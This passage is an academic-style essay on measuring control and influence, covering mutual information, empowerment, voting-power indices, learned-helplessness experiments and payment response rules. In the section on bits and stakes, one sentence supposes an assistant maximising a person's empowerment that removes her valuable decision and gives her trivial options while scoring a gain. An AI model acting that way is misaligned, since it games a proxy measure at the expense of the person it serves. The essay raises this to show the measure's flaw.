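Estimating mutual information from a record of what an agent does and what happens next can give a score that is far too low. Suppose a person takes door 1 every day and so ends up in room 1 every day. There is no uncertainty about the room, so H(Y) is 0 and the mutual information is 0 as well, even though any of the other three doors would have taken them somewhere else. The score is zero because the person always takes the same door, and it would also be zero if all four doors led to room 1.

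Watching can also give a score that is too high. In the second toy program, if a fair coin sets the past, the choice and the outcome match every time, so their mutual information is 1 bit, although the correct score is zero. Mutual information can't be used to detect this error because it is symmetric. For example, a barometer carries as much information about the air pressure as the pressure does about the barometer.

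We can fix this by calculating with P(y | do(x)), the distribution of outcomes under an intervention. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain that the observed joint distribution is not enough and that we have to "probe" the system by intervening. That corrects the score for the toy program. For the person with settled habits, we also have to decide how often to set each option, since an intervention that picked door 1 every day would still give zero. One simple rule is to pick all the options equally often. Observed data can sometimes replace an experiment, if the choice and the outcome have no common cause and the outcome does not affect the choice. But a record of someone who only used door 1 doesn't show where the other doors lead.

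A measure built for robots in 2021 already combined these ideas. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that a robot arm can move an object only when it is close enough to touch it. How much influence the arm has therefore depends on the situation. For a current state s, they measure it by

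C(s) = I(S′; A | S = s)

where A is the robot's action and S′ is the object's state one step later. They calculate this as if the robot picked its actions uniformly at random, so the score does not depend on how the robot usually behaves.

To calculate the score, the researchers trained a neural network to predict where the object would be after each action. On a simulated task in which an arm picks up objects, they tested how well the score separated situations where the arm could affect the object from those where it could not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score reached 0.97, compared with 0.79 for checking whether the arm and the object were in contact. The right answers came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm could move in one step, so these figures are approximate.

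If the arm is next to the object and moves away, it still counts as having influence, because another action would have pushed the object. Seitzer and colleagues accept this seemingly odd result. Their score describes what the robot could affect in a situation and doesn't show whether a particular action caused anything. This is an advantage for measuring steering, since leaving an object alone when one could have moved it also decides where it ends up.

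### Channel capacity and empowerment

Picking all the options equally often is convenient, but it makes the score depend on how we list the options. Suppose doors 3 and 4 in the corridor lead to the same room. If the person picks doors evenly, they end up in rooms 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each and in the shared room half the time. The mutual information is ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits. They could instead end up in each room a third of the time, for example by taking doors 1 and 2 with probability 1/3 each and doors 3 and 4 with probability 1/6 each. The mutual information is then log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is the highest that any way of picking doors can give.

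This maximum is the *channel capacity*, a term that comes from the study of communication:

C = max<sub>p(x)</sub> I(X; Y), calculated with P(y | do(x))

Engineers use channel capacity to measure how much information a noisy telephone line can carry, where the choice is the signal sent and the outcome is the signal received. The capacity depends only on how choices affect outcomes. Adding ten more doors to the shared room would lower the score for picking every door with equal probability, but the capacity would still be log<sub>2</sub> 3.

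In harder cases, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can find the best mixture of options. It starts with equal weights and scores each option by how far its outcomes differ from the overall mixture of outcomes. It then raises the weights of the options with higher scores and repeats. In the corridor, doors 1 and 2 start with a score of 2 bits each, and doors 3 and 4 with 1 bit each. The algorithm multiplies each weight by 2 to the power of its score, which is 4 for the first two doors and 2 for the others. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which is already the best mixture, so one round is enough here.

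The best mixture for the faulty switch uses both positions equally often, which gives a capacity of 1 − H(f), where f is the failure rate and H(f) is the entropy of an event with probability f.

| Switch fails | Probability difference | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 bit |
| 10 percent of the time | 0.8 | 0.53 bits |
| 25 percent | 0.5 | 0.19 bits |
| 50 percent | 0 | 0 bits |
| 90 percent | −0.8 | 0.53 bits |

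Probability difference and capacity are both zero when the switch fails 50 percent of the time, but capacity falls much faster at first. A switch that fails a quarter of the time has half the probability difference of a perfect one and less than a fifth of its capacity. Capacity also has no sign, so it is the same at a 90 percent failure rate as at 10 percent. It measures all the control the person could have if they knew how the switch was wired.

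Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), applied channel capacity to agents and used the name "empowerment" for the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later observations. They proposed it as a general-purpose goal for animals and robots, because a bacterium in sugary water, a chimpanzee of high status and a person with money all have more options than they would otherwise. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) connects empowerment with the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, according to which people learn to avoid situations where their actions have no effect or only a random one.

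Many results take more than one action to bring about, so Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv define empowerment for a sequence of n actions:

𝔈<sub>n</sub> = max I(A<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t+1</sub>, …, A<sub>t+n−1</sub>; O<sub>t+n</sub>)

The As are the actions, O is what the agent observes after the last of them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the possible action sequences. If each sequence has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can reach and tell apart.

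Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), calculate empowerment for an agent on an infinite grid of squares. At each step the agent can move to one of the four neighbouring squares or stay where it is, and it always knows its position. After n steps it can be on any of 2n² + 2n + 1 squares. Its empowerment is therefore log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.32 bits, for one step, and log<sub>2</sub> 61, or 5.93 bits, for five.

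The next experiment adds a box to the grid. If the box can't move, it blocks the agent, and five-step empowerment near it falls to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent affects the box's position as well as its own. But if the agent can't see the box it is pushing, its empowerment goes back to 5.93 bits everywhere.

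The last result follows from the definition, which counts only effects that the agent can observe. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as quantifying the options "available and visible" to an organism. This restriction suits an animal or robot that has to work out its own empowerment from what it senses, but it makes empowerment less suitable as a measure of how far someone steers the future. A person who leaves money to a stranger in their will may transform the stranger's life, yet has zero empowerment over it because they will not be there to see it. We can include such effects by replacing the agent's observation with the actual state of the world. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) also allows this version, but asks researchers to state clearly when they use it.

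Takahashi and Hayashi also point out that the number of bits can depend on how finely one measures the outcome. Take a dimmer that can set a lamp to any brightness. If we distinguish 10 levels, the capacity is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.3 bits. With 100 levels it is 6.6 bits, and with 1,000 it is 10. If the dimmer and our instruments were perfectly precise, the capacity would have no limit. Noise in real dimmers and eyes keeps it finite, but two people who use different resolutions will still get different scores for the same lamp. The score also depends on the number of steps, as it did on the grid. An empowerment figure therefore means little unless it comes with a resolution and a time horizon.

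### What the agent knows and wants

A hallway light has a switch at each end and is lit when both switches are in the same position. A person at one end has her eyes shut and doesn't know how the other switch is set. Whichever position she chooses, the chance of light is 50 percent, so by this calculation her empowerment is zero. If we calculate her empowerment separately for each position of the other switch, it is 1 bit in both cases, because her own switch then determines whether the light is on.

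Salge and colleagues call the second kind of calculation state-dependent empowerment. Its average is never lower than the empowerment of an agent who can't tell which state the world is in. An agent who can tell only some states apart falls in between.

Most calculations of n-step empowerment also assume that the agent plans its whole sequence of actions in advance. If the woman in the hallway has her eyes shut, a second flick of the switch gains her nothing, since any fixed sequence leaves a 50 percent chance of light. If she can look after the first flick, she can flick the switch back when the result isn't what she wanted, which gives her complete control. People usually see the results of their actions as they go, so a calculation with fixed plans can badly underestimate how much they steer.

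*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent's empowerment also falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it can't predict accurately. In simulation, agents that maximised their own empowerment ended up avoiding collisions with each other.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish between *objective* empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of each action's outcomes, and *subjective* empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. An agent can have either kind without the other. The pedestrian who no longer believes in crossing buttons has objective but not subjective empowerment at a crossing where the button works. Someone who trusts the button at the timed crossing has only subjective empowerment. Counterfactual dependence matches the objective kind, since whether the light responds to the button doesn't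 depend on what anyone believes.

A second distinction is whether the measure takes the agent's goals into account. *Potential* empowerment, the usual kind, assumes that the agent is free to take any of its actions. *Actual* empowerment counts only the actions consistent with its goals. Wilson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football example from Polani, a co-author. A player with the ball can send it in many directions and so has high potential empowerment. In front of an open goal, a player who wants to score has only one reasonable option, so actual empowerment is lower.

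A simulated agent in a T-shaped maze illustrates these ideas. One arm of the T contains cheese and the other an electric shock. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and a cue at the bottom of the T shows which one. The agent can go left, right or to the cue, but once it enters an arm it is stuck there.

At the start, left and right both offer a 50 percent chance of cheese, so the agent can tell only two kinds of result apart and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it goes straight into an arm, every later action leads to the same observation and its empowerment drops to zero. If it visits the cue first, all three actions have different, predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58 bits. The rise comes from a change in what the agent knows. An onlooker who could see the cheese would have calculated 1.58 bits from the start, because the three actions have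 three different results wherever the cheese is.

By the same reasoning, an agent that likes cheese will always go to the cue and then to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is always zero. Wilson and colleagues suggest that actual empowerment could still be useful for classifying agents, but it is a poor measure of steering. The agent gets what it wants every time because it responds correctly to the cue. For Lewis, control requires that what an agent does depends on what it wants. But the more firmly an agent's wants guide its actions, the lower its actual empowerment, as if this dependence were a loss of control. Potential empowerment avoids this mistake because it is based on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, including in ways it had no wish to.

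### Bits and stakes

Even with the right kind of empowerment, measures in bits and measures such as the range can give very different scores, as they do for the following choices.

| Choice | Range of average payoff | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse a gift of $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 bit |
| Raise a 50 percent chance of $1,000,000 to 51 percent, or leave it | $10,000 | 0.00007 bits |
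| Take $500, or toss a coin for $1,000 or nothing | $0 | 1 bit |
| Open one of four rooms containing $0, $100, $200 and $300 | $300 | 2 bits |
| Paint a wall in one of 1,024 colours, all equally good | $0 | 10 bits |

The gift scores highest when we measure range, and the paint scores zero. When we measure capacity in bits, the paint scores highest, at ten times the gift's score. Capacity depends on how many outcomes the agent can reliably tell apart and select, so reducing the gift to a dollar would not change it. The range depends on the gap between the best and worst averages, so it would stay the same if two of the four rooms were closed, as long as the rooms with $0 and $300 stayed open.

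The second row shows that the two measures also scale differently when the chances are small. If the choice raised the probability by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, the range would be ten times smaller, at $1,000, but the capacity would be about a hundred times smaller, because near 50 percent it shrinks with the square of the difference in probability. A slight influence over something enormous is therefore close to zero when measured in bits, which is a particular problem for actions such as voting in a large election.

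Klyubin and colleagues present it as the main advantage of their measure that it ignores what is at stake for the agent. Because the measure does not depend on the "meaning" of actions or states, they can apply the same formula to a bacterium and a chess player. But for an agent with preferences, steering means bringing about outcomes it prefers, and a measure that leaves out preferences can't distinguish this from merely affecting what happens.

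Wilson and colleagues found a similar problem with their maze. In a standard software version, the agent also observes its position, so every action leads to a different observation and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. They suggest counting only the observations the agent has preferences about. For someone who doesn't care about the wall's colour, all 1,024 colours would then count as one outcome, and the score would fall from 10 bits to zero. This removes trivial variety, but accepting a gift of a dollar would still score as much as accepting a million.

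We could instead give each outcome a value that reflects how much the agent cares about it, and calculate the range of average values. This works well if the agent knows exactly what it wants. Someone who only wants money loses nothing when the rooms with $100 and $200 close, since she was never going to open them.

Variety matters more when the agent's wants may change. Salge and colleagues begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open. They treat empowerment as a stand-in for this kind of preparedness. A person who might want a quiet room tomorrow and a sunny one next week has a reason to keep all four doors open, even if today she would use only one. Capacity reflects this reason, unlike the range for today's wants, but it does not distinguish options she may come to need from options she never will. An assistant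 designed to maximise a person's empowerment could therefore take away her decision about the million dollars, give her a choice of 1,024 paint colours instead, and record a gain of 9 bits.

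## Getting a good outcome and bringing it about

The pedestrian at the timed crossing got her green light, but it did not depend on her. The political philosopher Brian Barry set out how getting an outcome relates to bringing it about in a 1980 article, "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" His answer was an equation:

success = decisiveness + luck

*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes Barry's definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is how much trying raises the probability of getting what you want. Suppose a resident wants a new bridge for her village, and the chance of getting it is 50 percent if she does nothing and 60 percent if she campaigns. If she campaigns, her 60 percent success is made up of 50 points of luck and 10 of decisiveness. Decisiveness measures counterfactual dependence because it is the difference between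 the probability of the outcome if she tries and the probability if she doesn't.

Barry reserved "power" for something broader, which is how much opposition a person can overcome. A person's power therefore depends on how they would fare if other people wanted different things. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests usually coincide with those of the United States and Costa Rica's do so less often, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

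### Four partners and a vote

Laruelle and Valenciano (2004), in *Success versus decisiveness*, give Barry's equation an exact form for voting. A voter is successful if the result is the one she voted for. She is decisive if she is successful and the result would have been different had she voted the other way. She is lucky if she is successful but not decisive, although they think "irrelevance" might be a better name for this. The probability of being successful is always the probability of being decisive plus the probability of being lucky, whatever the voting rule and however people tend to vote.

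In a hypothetical firm with four partners, Ann, Ben and Cal have two votes each and Dee has one. A motion needs at least four of the seven votes to pass, and each partner decides how to vote by tossing a fair coin. Any two of Ann, Ben and Cal can pass a motion without Dee, but any one of them and Dee together have only three votes. So Dee's vote never affects the result, and the other three are in effect a committee of three with majority rule.

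Suppose Ann votes yes.

| Ben and Cal | Probability | Result | Result if Ann had voted no | Ann is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote yes | 1/4 | Passes | Passes | Lucky |
| One yes, one no | 1/2 | Passes | Fails | Decisive |
| Both vote no | 1/4 | Fails | Fails | Unsuccessful |

Ann is decisive half the time and lucky a quarter of the time, so her success is 3/4. The figures are the same when she votes no. Dee is never decisive, but her coin matches the result half the time, so her luck and success are both 1/2. Measuring the partners' influence by how often they win would give Dee two thirds as much as Ann.

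### A formula for coin-tossers

Ann's and Dee's figures both satisfy a second equation:

2 × success = 1 + decisiveness

Twice a voter's success equals one plus her decisiveness. For Ann this is 2 × 3/4 = 1 + 1/2, and for Dee it is 2 × 1/2 = 1 + 0. A decisive voter always gets the result she voted for, as long as an extra yes vote can never defeat a motion. When a voter isn't decisive, the other votes settle the result, and her own vote, decided by a fair coin, matches it half the time. So success equals decisiveness + ½(1 − decisiveness), and doubling both sides gives the equation.

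Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley published this relation in 1979 and remarked that the usual index of success was just the usual index of decisiveness "in disguise", which would make it unnecessary to measure the two separately. Laruelle and Valenciano think the equation is correct but has misled people. They prove that it holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely.

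The proof compares voting rules. Take three voters, A, B and C, with any probabilities for their votes. Let y be the probability that all three vote yes, z the probability that A votes no while B and C vote yes, and n the total probability that A votes no.

If a motion needs all three votes, A succeeds whenever everyone votes yes and whenever A votes no. A is decisive whenever B and C both vote yes. So A's success is y + n and A's decisiveness is y + z. Now suppose instead that the rule ignores A, and a motion passes if B and C both vote yes. A still succeeds when everyone votes yes, but a no from A succeeds only if B or C also votes no. A's success is y + n − z, and A's decisiveness is 0. If the equation holds under both rules, then

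2(y + n) = 1 + y + z

2(y + n − z) = 1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2z = y + z, so y = z, which means that when B and C both vote yes, A must be equally likely to vote either way. Further rules give the same result for the other combinations of votes, and for B and C in A's place. Any two patterns that differ in only one person's vote are therefore equally likely. Since we can get from any pattern to any other by switching votes one at a time, all the patterns must be equally likely.

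Real votes are rarely like independent coin flips. Suppose three friends always vote the same way, yes half the time and no half the time, and the majority decides. Each friend always gets the outcome they voted for, but none is ever decisive, because the other two would outvote a friend who switched. Each therefore has a decisiveness of 0 and a success of 1, whereas the equation would give a success of 1/2.

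Even when everyone votes by coin toss, success can differ where decisiveness doesn't. If a motion needs all three votes, a voter who votes yes gets her way only a quarter of the time and a voter who votes no always does, but both are decisive a quarter of the time. Laruelle and Valenciano apply this distinction to voting rules for the European Union's Council of Ministers, where member states seemed especially worried about having to accept proposals they had opposed.

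### The permanent minority

*Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) discusses an election in which votes are as far from independent as they can be. A territory with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters regularly votes on white supremacy. White voters always vote for it and black voters always vote against it. It passes each time by 1,000,001 votes, so no single voter is ever decisive. The white voters' success is 1, all of it luck, and the black voters' success is 0.

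If power is measured by decisiveness, a black voter has exactly as much of it as a white one. Barry's followers accept this and say that members of the minority are unlucky but no less powerful as individuals. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh disagrees, arguing that white voters have the "power of numbers", which a person has when others are disposed to act with her towards what she wants, even if she has no power over them.

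To measure this power, Abizadeh gives some credit to winning votes that were not crucial. He calls this *partial efficacy*. When five people vote under majority rule, a vote for the winning side scores 1 if that side has three votes, 3/4 if it has four and 3/5 if it has five. A vote for the losing side scores 0.

Ingham and Kolodny reply that partial efficacy doesn't distinguish black voters from white ones if we change one vote and leave the rest alone. A white voter who votes yes is on the winning side with 2,000,000 others, and a black voter who voted yes would be on it with 2,000,001 others, so their scores for voting yes are practically the same. Either of them would score 0 for voting no.

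White voters have an advantage only if one white voter's switch would lead other white voters to switch too. That doesn't follow from their always voting alike, because a common cause can make their votes match, as in the second toy program. The white voters also can't be influencing one another, since the power of numbers is supposed to exist even when everyone votes secretly and at the same moment.

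The remaining possibility is a backtracking counterfactual. If this white voter had voted no, perhaps it would have been because some change in society had turned all the white voters against the motion. Ingham and Kolodny reject backtracking for questions about power, but they also doubt that it would help here. The smallest change to the past that gets one white voter to vote no might be conversations with a colleague that changed only his mind. He would then lose by 2,000,000 votes to 1,000,001, like any black voter.

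They also give an example in which someone who is usually outvoted scores higher on Abizadeh's own measure. There are five voters. Voter 1 always disagrees with voters 4 and 5. Voters 2 and 3 usually side with voters 4 and 5, but with probability p they side with voter 1. Let p be 0.2, and take a motion that voter 1 supports. The table gives the average partial efficacy of each vote that voters 1 and 5 could cast, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed.

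| | If they vote yes | If they vote no |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, usually in the minority | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Voter 5, usually in the majority | 0.15 | 0.60 |

If voter 1 votes no, for instance, there is a 20 percent chance that voters 2 and 3 vote yes, in which case her vote is decisive and scores 1. There is an 80 percent chance that everyone else also votes no, in which case she scores 3/5. Her average score is 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68. Voter 1 is on the losing side four times out of five, but she is decisive the fifth time, whereas voter 5 is never decisive. Voter 1 scores higher than voter 5 for both options whenever p is greater than 3/23, or about 13 percent. Ingham and Kolodny show that changing the scores doesn't avoid the problem, as long as a winning vote counts for less when the winning side is larger.

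Abizadeh could resist this example by allowing backtracking, but that also has awkward results. Suppose three voters always vote together, with yes and no equally likely, until voter 1 starts making up his own mind. With backtracking, his score falls to 1/6, while the other two score 2/3 each. Thinking for himself has made the three voters unequal, just as reducing the weight of his vote would.

Abizadeh also wants to avoid saying that a democracy should compensate libertarians or Bolsheviks for always losing. He therefore defines persistent minorities by their social position, such as their race or language, and not by their opinions. Ingham and Kolodny answer that backtracking doesn't respect this distinction. Suppose a million people always vote as the Bolshevik leaders advise and everybody else always votes the opposite way. If one of the million had voted differently, it would have been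 because the leaders had given different advice, so he would still have lost.

Ingham and Kolodny's conclusion seems right for a measure of what depends on one person's choice. In their territory, a black voter's ballot and a white voter's ballot can make equally little difference. But equal decisiveness does not make the arrangement fair, and Ingham and Kolodny mention other grounds on which black voters might object to it: they never get what they want, the resulting policies oppress them, and the white voters *as a group* are always decisive, since the motion would have failed if all of them had opposed it. This last objection is also about counterfactual dependence, but the variable is how two million people vote rather than how one person votes.

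### Luck that lasts

The political scientist Keith Dowding uses the term *systematic luck* for cases where people regularly get what they want without having to act, because of how their society works. His main example is capitalists. He argues that governments that have to win elections can't risk moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists often don't need to intervene.

Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians even without trying to affect policy, because a government's chances at the next election depend heavily on how businesses behave. They add that if outcomes match a group's interests year after year, chance can't be the whole explanation. Unequal power keeps producing the match, and the Scandinavian countries show that political choices can change how unequal that power is.

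The first objection is partly about which variable to change in the counterfactual. If capitalists had lobbied less, policy might have been the same, and by that test they were lucky. If they had invested less, the government might have changed course or fallen, so policy depended on what they did. An agent can have no influence through one kind of action and a lot through another.

The second objection is a good reason to use the word "luck" carefully, but it doesn't affect the equation. Laruelle and Valenciano use "luck" to mean only success without decisiveness, whether it comes from a coin toss, a friend in government or centuries of injustice.

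### The same shocks, with and without control

Psychologists have separated outcomes from control in experiments. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, gave two groups of dogs the same amount of electric shock but let only one group stop it. Each dog hung in a harness with its head between two panels and received 64 shocks over about an hour and a half. Dogs in the Escape group could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. In the "yoked" group, pressing did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the Escape group's average for that shock. A third group received no shocks in the harness.

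A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box divided into two compartments by a barrier as high as the dog's shoulder. In each trial, some of the lights went out, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. Every dog could now avoid the shock by jumping the barrier in time, or end it by jumping later. Each group had eight dogs, and each dog had ten trials.

| Group | Average time to jump | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times |
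|---|---|---|---|
| Could end the shocks in the harness | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks in the harness | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The dogs that had controlled their shocks did about as well as those that had received none, so the shocks alone could not explain why the yoked dogs failed. When the researchers retested the six worst yoked dogs a week later, five still failed every trial.

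The groups were small, and Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs from the Escape group because they never learned to press the panel, which could have made the group look better than it was. They still tested one of the two in the box, and it escaped normally, but the other was too ill to test. The yoking was also looser than most descriptions suggest. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, recall that each yoked dog had a partner in the Escape group whose presses ended the shock for both, but according to the 1967 paper, the researchers set the length of the yoked dogs' shocks from the Escape group's averages. Later experiments did pair rats one to one. One rat can end the shocks to its tail by turning a wheel, and its partner receives identical shocks whatever the partner does.

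In 1967, Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. A shock was as likely to end if they didn't press the panel as if they did. To learn this, a dog has to notice what happens when it doesn't press as well as when it does. Many behaviourists at the time thought that animals learned only from what followed their responses.

A second experiment in the same paper supported this idea. Some dogs first learned to jump the barrier and then received inescapable shocks in the harness. Back in the box, they still escaped about as well as dogs that had received no shocks in the harness. Other dogs also had their first shocks in the box, but those shocks ended regardless of what the dogs did. These dogs later failed to escape about as often as dogs with no earlier experience of the box, so having had control protected the first group.

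Half a century later, Maier and Seligman reversed their own explanation. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they write that "the original theory got it backwards". Passivity is an animal's unlearned, default response to prolonged bad events, and it comes from the activity of serotonin-releasing cells in a part of the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus. Animals can learn that they have control.

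Baratta and colleagues describe the evidence for this, which comes mostly from male rats. Shocks that a rat cannot stop activate these cells much more strongly than identical shocks that it can stop. Blocking the cells prevents inescapable shocks from making rats passive, and activating them with a drug, without any shocks, makes rats behave as though they had received inescapable ones. When a rat does have control, a region at the front of its brain detects this and quietens the brainstem. Learning that it has control also changes how this region responds to later shocks, which would explain why the dogs that had first learned to jump the barrier were protected.

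The revised theory gives a different account of what the animals learn, but it keeps the finding that control makes a difference. In both versions, animals with the same history of shocks behave differently because only some of the animals could end the shocks. Control doesn't remove every effect of the shocks, though. Rats that can end them release as much stress hormone as their yoked partners and lose as much of their preference for sugar water.

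### Do people want outcomes to depend on them?

Control usually gets people better outcomes, so it is hard to tell whether they also value it for its own sake. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, tried to hold the outcomes constant. Twenty-four students played imaginary slot machines that paid out coloured tokens worth fictional money. One kind gave green tokens 70 percent of the time, the other gave blue tokens 70 percent of the time, and both gave red tokens otherwise.

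Before each round of six plays, the students chose a "room" with two machines in it. Some rooms had two machines of the same kind, so it made no difference which one the students played. Other rooms had one machine of each kind. The researchers measured the difference between the machines in a room with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which was 0 bits when they were the same and 0.7 bits when they were different. When all the machines paid the same on average, the students chose the room with two different machines significantly more often than chance, a large effect of about one standard deviation.

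The students in the first experiment might simply have liked seeing more colours, so the researchers ran a second with another 24 students. A computer played in one of the two rooms, taking the machines in turn, and the student played in the other. A room with two different machines produced the same variety of colours whoever was playing. The students chose such a room more often when they would be playing in it themselves, though the effect was about half as large as in the first experiment. They showed no preference for it when the computer would be playing there.

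Mistry and Liljeholm suggest that control may have intrinsic value for people, but their design allows a simpler explanation. The value of the tokens changed every few rounds, always after the student had chosen a room. After some of these changes, one kind of machine paid $2.30 on average and the other $1.60. A student in a room with two machines of the same kind might then be stuck with the worse kind, while a student with one of each could switch to the better one. Mistry and Liljeholm count the mixed room as worth $1.95, the average of its two machines, but a student who always played the better machine there would have averaged $2.30. Students may therefore have preferred the mixed room as a sensible precaution. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker, or absent, if the values had never changed.

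Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, asked what sort of control people look for when they don't yet know what they will want. Their 71 participants made 132 choices between virtual rooms, each a three-by-three grid. A gold coin would appear at random on one of the eight outer squares, and one of the room's moves might reach it. The rooms differed in how many moves they offered and how predictable those moves were.

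For example, suppose one room has four moves, each of which leads for certain to a different outer square. Another room also has four moves, but each leads to one of two squares with equal probability, so that all eight squares are possible. A player can reach four of the eight squares every time in the first room, and any of the eight half of the time in the second. Both rooms give a 50 percent chance of getting the coin and an empowerment of 2 bits. Someone who prefers one room to the other must therefore care about something that neither number measures.

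Most participants did have such preferences. A version of empowerment with an adjustable setting for how much certainty counts compared with possibility best described the choices of 50 of the 71 participants, and it predicted more than 80 percent of those choices. About two thirds of the 50 preferred having more squares they could possibly reach, and a third preferred having more they could reach for certain. Another 17 participants seemed simply to count the available moves. All participants also answered a questionnaire about how much control they thought they had over their lives. Those who felt more in control tended to care more about possibilities, but Modirshanechi and colleagues say they need more data to be sure.

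Children also notice when outcomes depend on what they do. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, showed 80 children aged five to ten, and 120 adults, three machines that turned one star into another, each with a large, a medium and a small slot. The first machine produced the same size of star from every slot. The second, the only one that combined variety with control, produced a star that matched the size of the slot. The third produced all three sizes at random.

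The researchers asked children and adults which machine they would keep for work, to make new things. The second was chosen by 49 percent of the children and 75 percent of the adults, and only 20 percent of the children chose the random one. (The paper reports that 66.7 percent of adults chose the random machine, which must be a misprint for 6.67, since 75 percent chose the second.) But when asked which machine they would keep to play with, the children divided almost evenly among the three. Adults still preferred the second, at 59 percent, but more of them chose the random machine for play than for work.

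In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine let people control the size of a star while its brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73 percent of the children and 80 percent of the adults picked the one that controlled size. To make things brighter, 71 percent of the children and 88 percent of the adults picked the one that controlled brightness. Both groups could therefore tell which feature depended on their choice and ignore the one that varied at random.

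These results are good evidence that people understand dependence and look for it when they have something to make, but weaker evidence that they value it for its own sake. Someone who needs stars of particular sizes would want the second machine even if she didn't care about control, and the children's preference for it largely disappeared when they were only playing.

### Feeling in control

How people and animals act also depends on how much control they believe they have, which they can underestimate or overestimate. The yoked dogs had complete control in the box but mostly failed to use it. The dogs that had first learned to jump the barrier pressed the panels in the harness more often than dogs with no earlier experience of escaping, even though pressing did nothing.

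Hiroto (1974) found that beliefs alone could have a similar effect on people. He repeated the yoked experiment with volunteers, using unpleasant noise instead of shocks. Those who had been unable to stop the noise at first were worse at escaping it later, as the dogs had been with shocks. People also did worse if he had told them that the task was a matter of chance and not skill, or if they tended to think that outside forces controlled what happened to them. Neither his instructions nor their outlook changed whether their actions could stop the noise.

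A person's feeling of control can change even after they have acted. In a gambling task, people felt most in control when they knew both that they could have acted differently and that the outcome would then have been different. This was true even when they learned about the alternatives only after choosing, when the information could no longer affect how much the outcome had depended on them.

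## How another agent's response changes what depends on the choice

In the experiments on control, a machine or a fixed schedule determined what each action led to, but outside the laboratory other people often do. A parent, an employer or a benefits office responds differently depending on what we do. To work out how much depends on our choice, we then need to know the other agent's *response rule*, the function that maps each action we might take to that agent's response.

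Money makes the calculation easy. Let a be what a person earns in a year, and let b(a) be what a helper pays her after seeing a. (A helper who pays in advance, on a forecast of a, raises a further problem.) She ends up with

total = a + b(a)

Suppose she can earn nothing, $400,000 or $999,750. The table shows her total under four response rules, along with the range, the slope and the capacity in bits.

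| Response rule | Earns $0 | Earns $400,000 | Earns $999,750 | Range | Slope | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gift of $250 | $250 | $400,250 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Fixed gift of $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,999,750 | $999,750 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Top-up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the shortfall from $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 | $999,875 | $499,875 | ½ | 1.58 |

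If she earns $999,750, the $250 gift and the top-up both pay her $250 and leave her with a million dollars. The rules differ only in what they would have paid if she had earned less, so no record of that year could show which one applied.

The slope of the total is 1 plus the slope of the payment. A fixed gift doesn't vary with earnings, so each dollar she earns raises her total by a dollar. The top-up falls by a dollar for each dollar she earns, so her total stays the same. The half-payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so it works like a 50 percent tax. The slope can also be above 1 or below 0. If an employer matches every dollar a worker saves, the slope is 2. If a benefit falls by $1.20 for each dollar earned, the slope is −0.20, so working more leaves her poorer.

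The capacity stays at 1.58 bits under the half-payment because the three totals, though closer together, still differ. This assumes we can tell them apart. If we record only which $250,000 band a total falls in, $500,000 and $700,000 land in the same band and the capacity drops to 1 bit, while the capacity under each fixed gift doesn't change.

### A larger gift can constrain less

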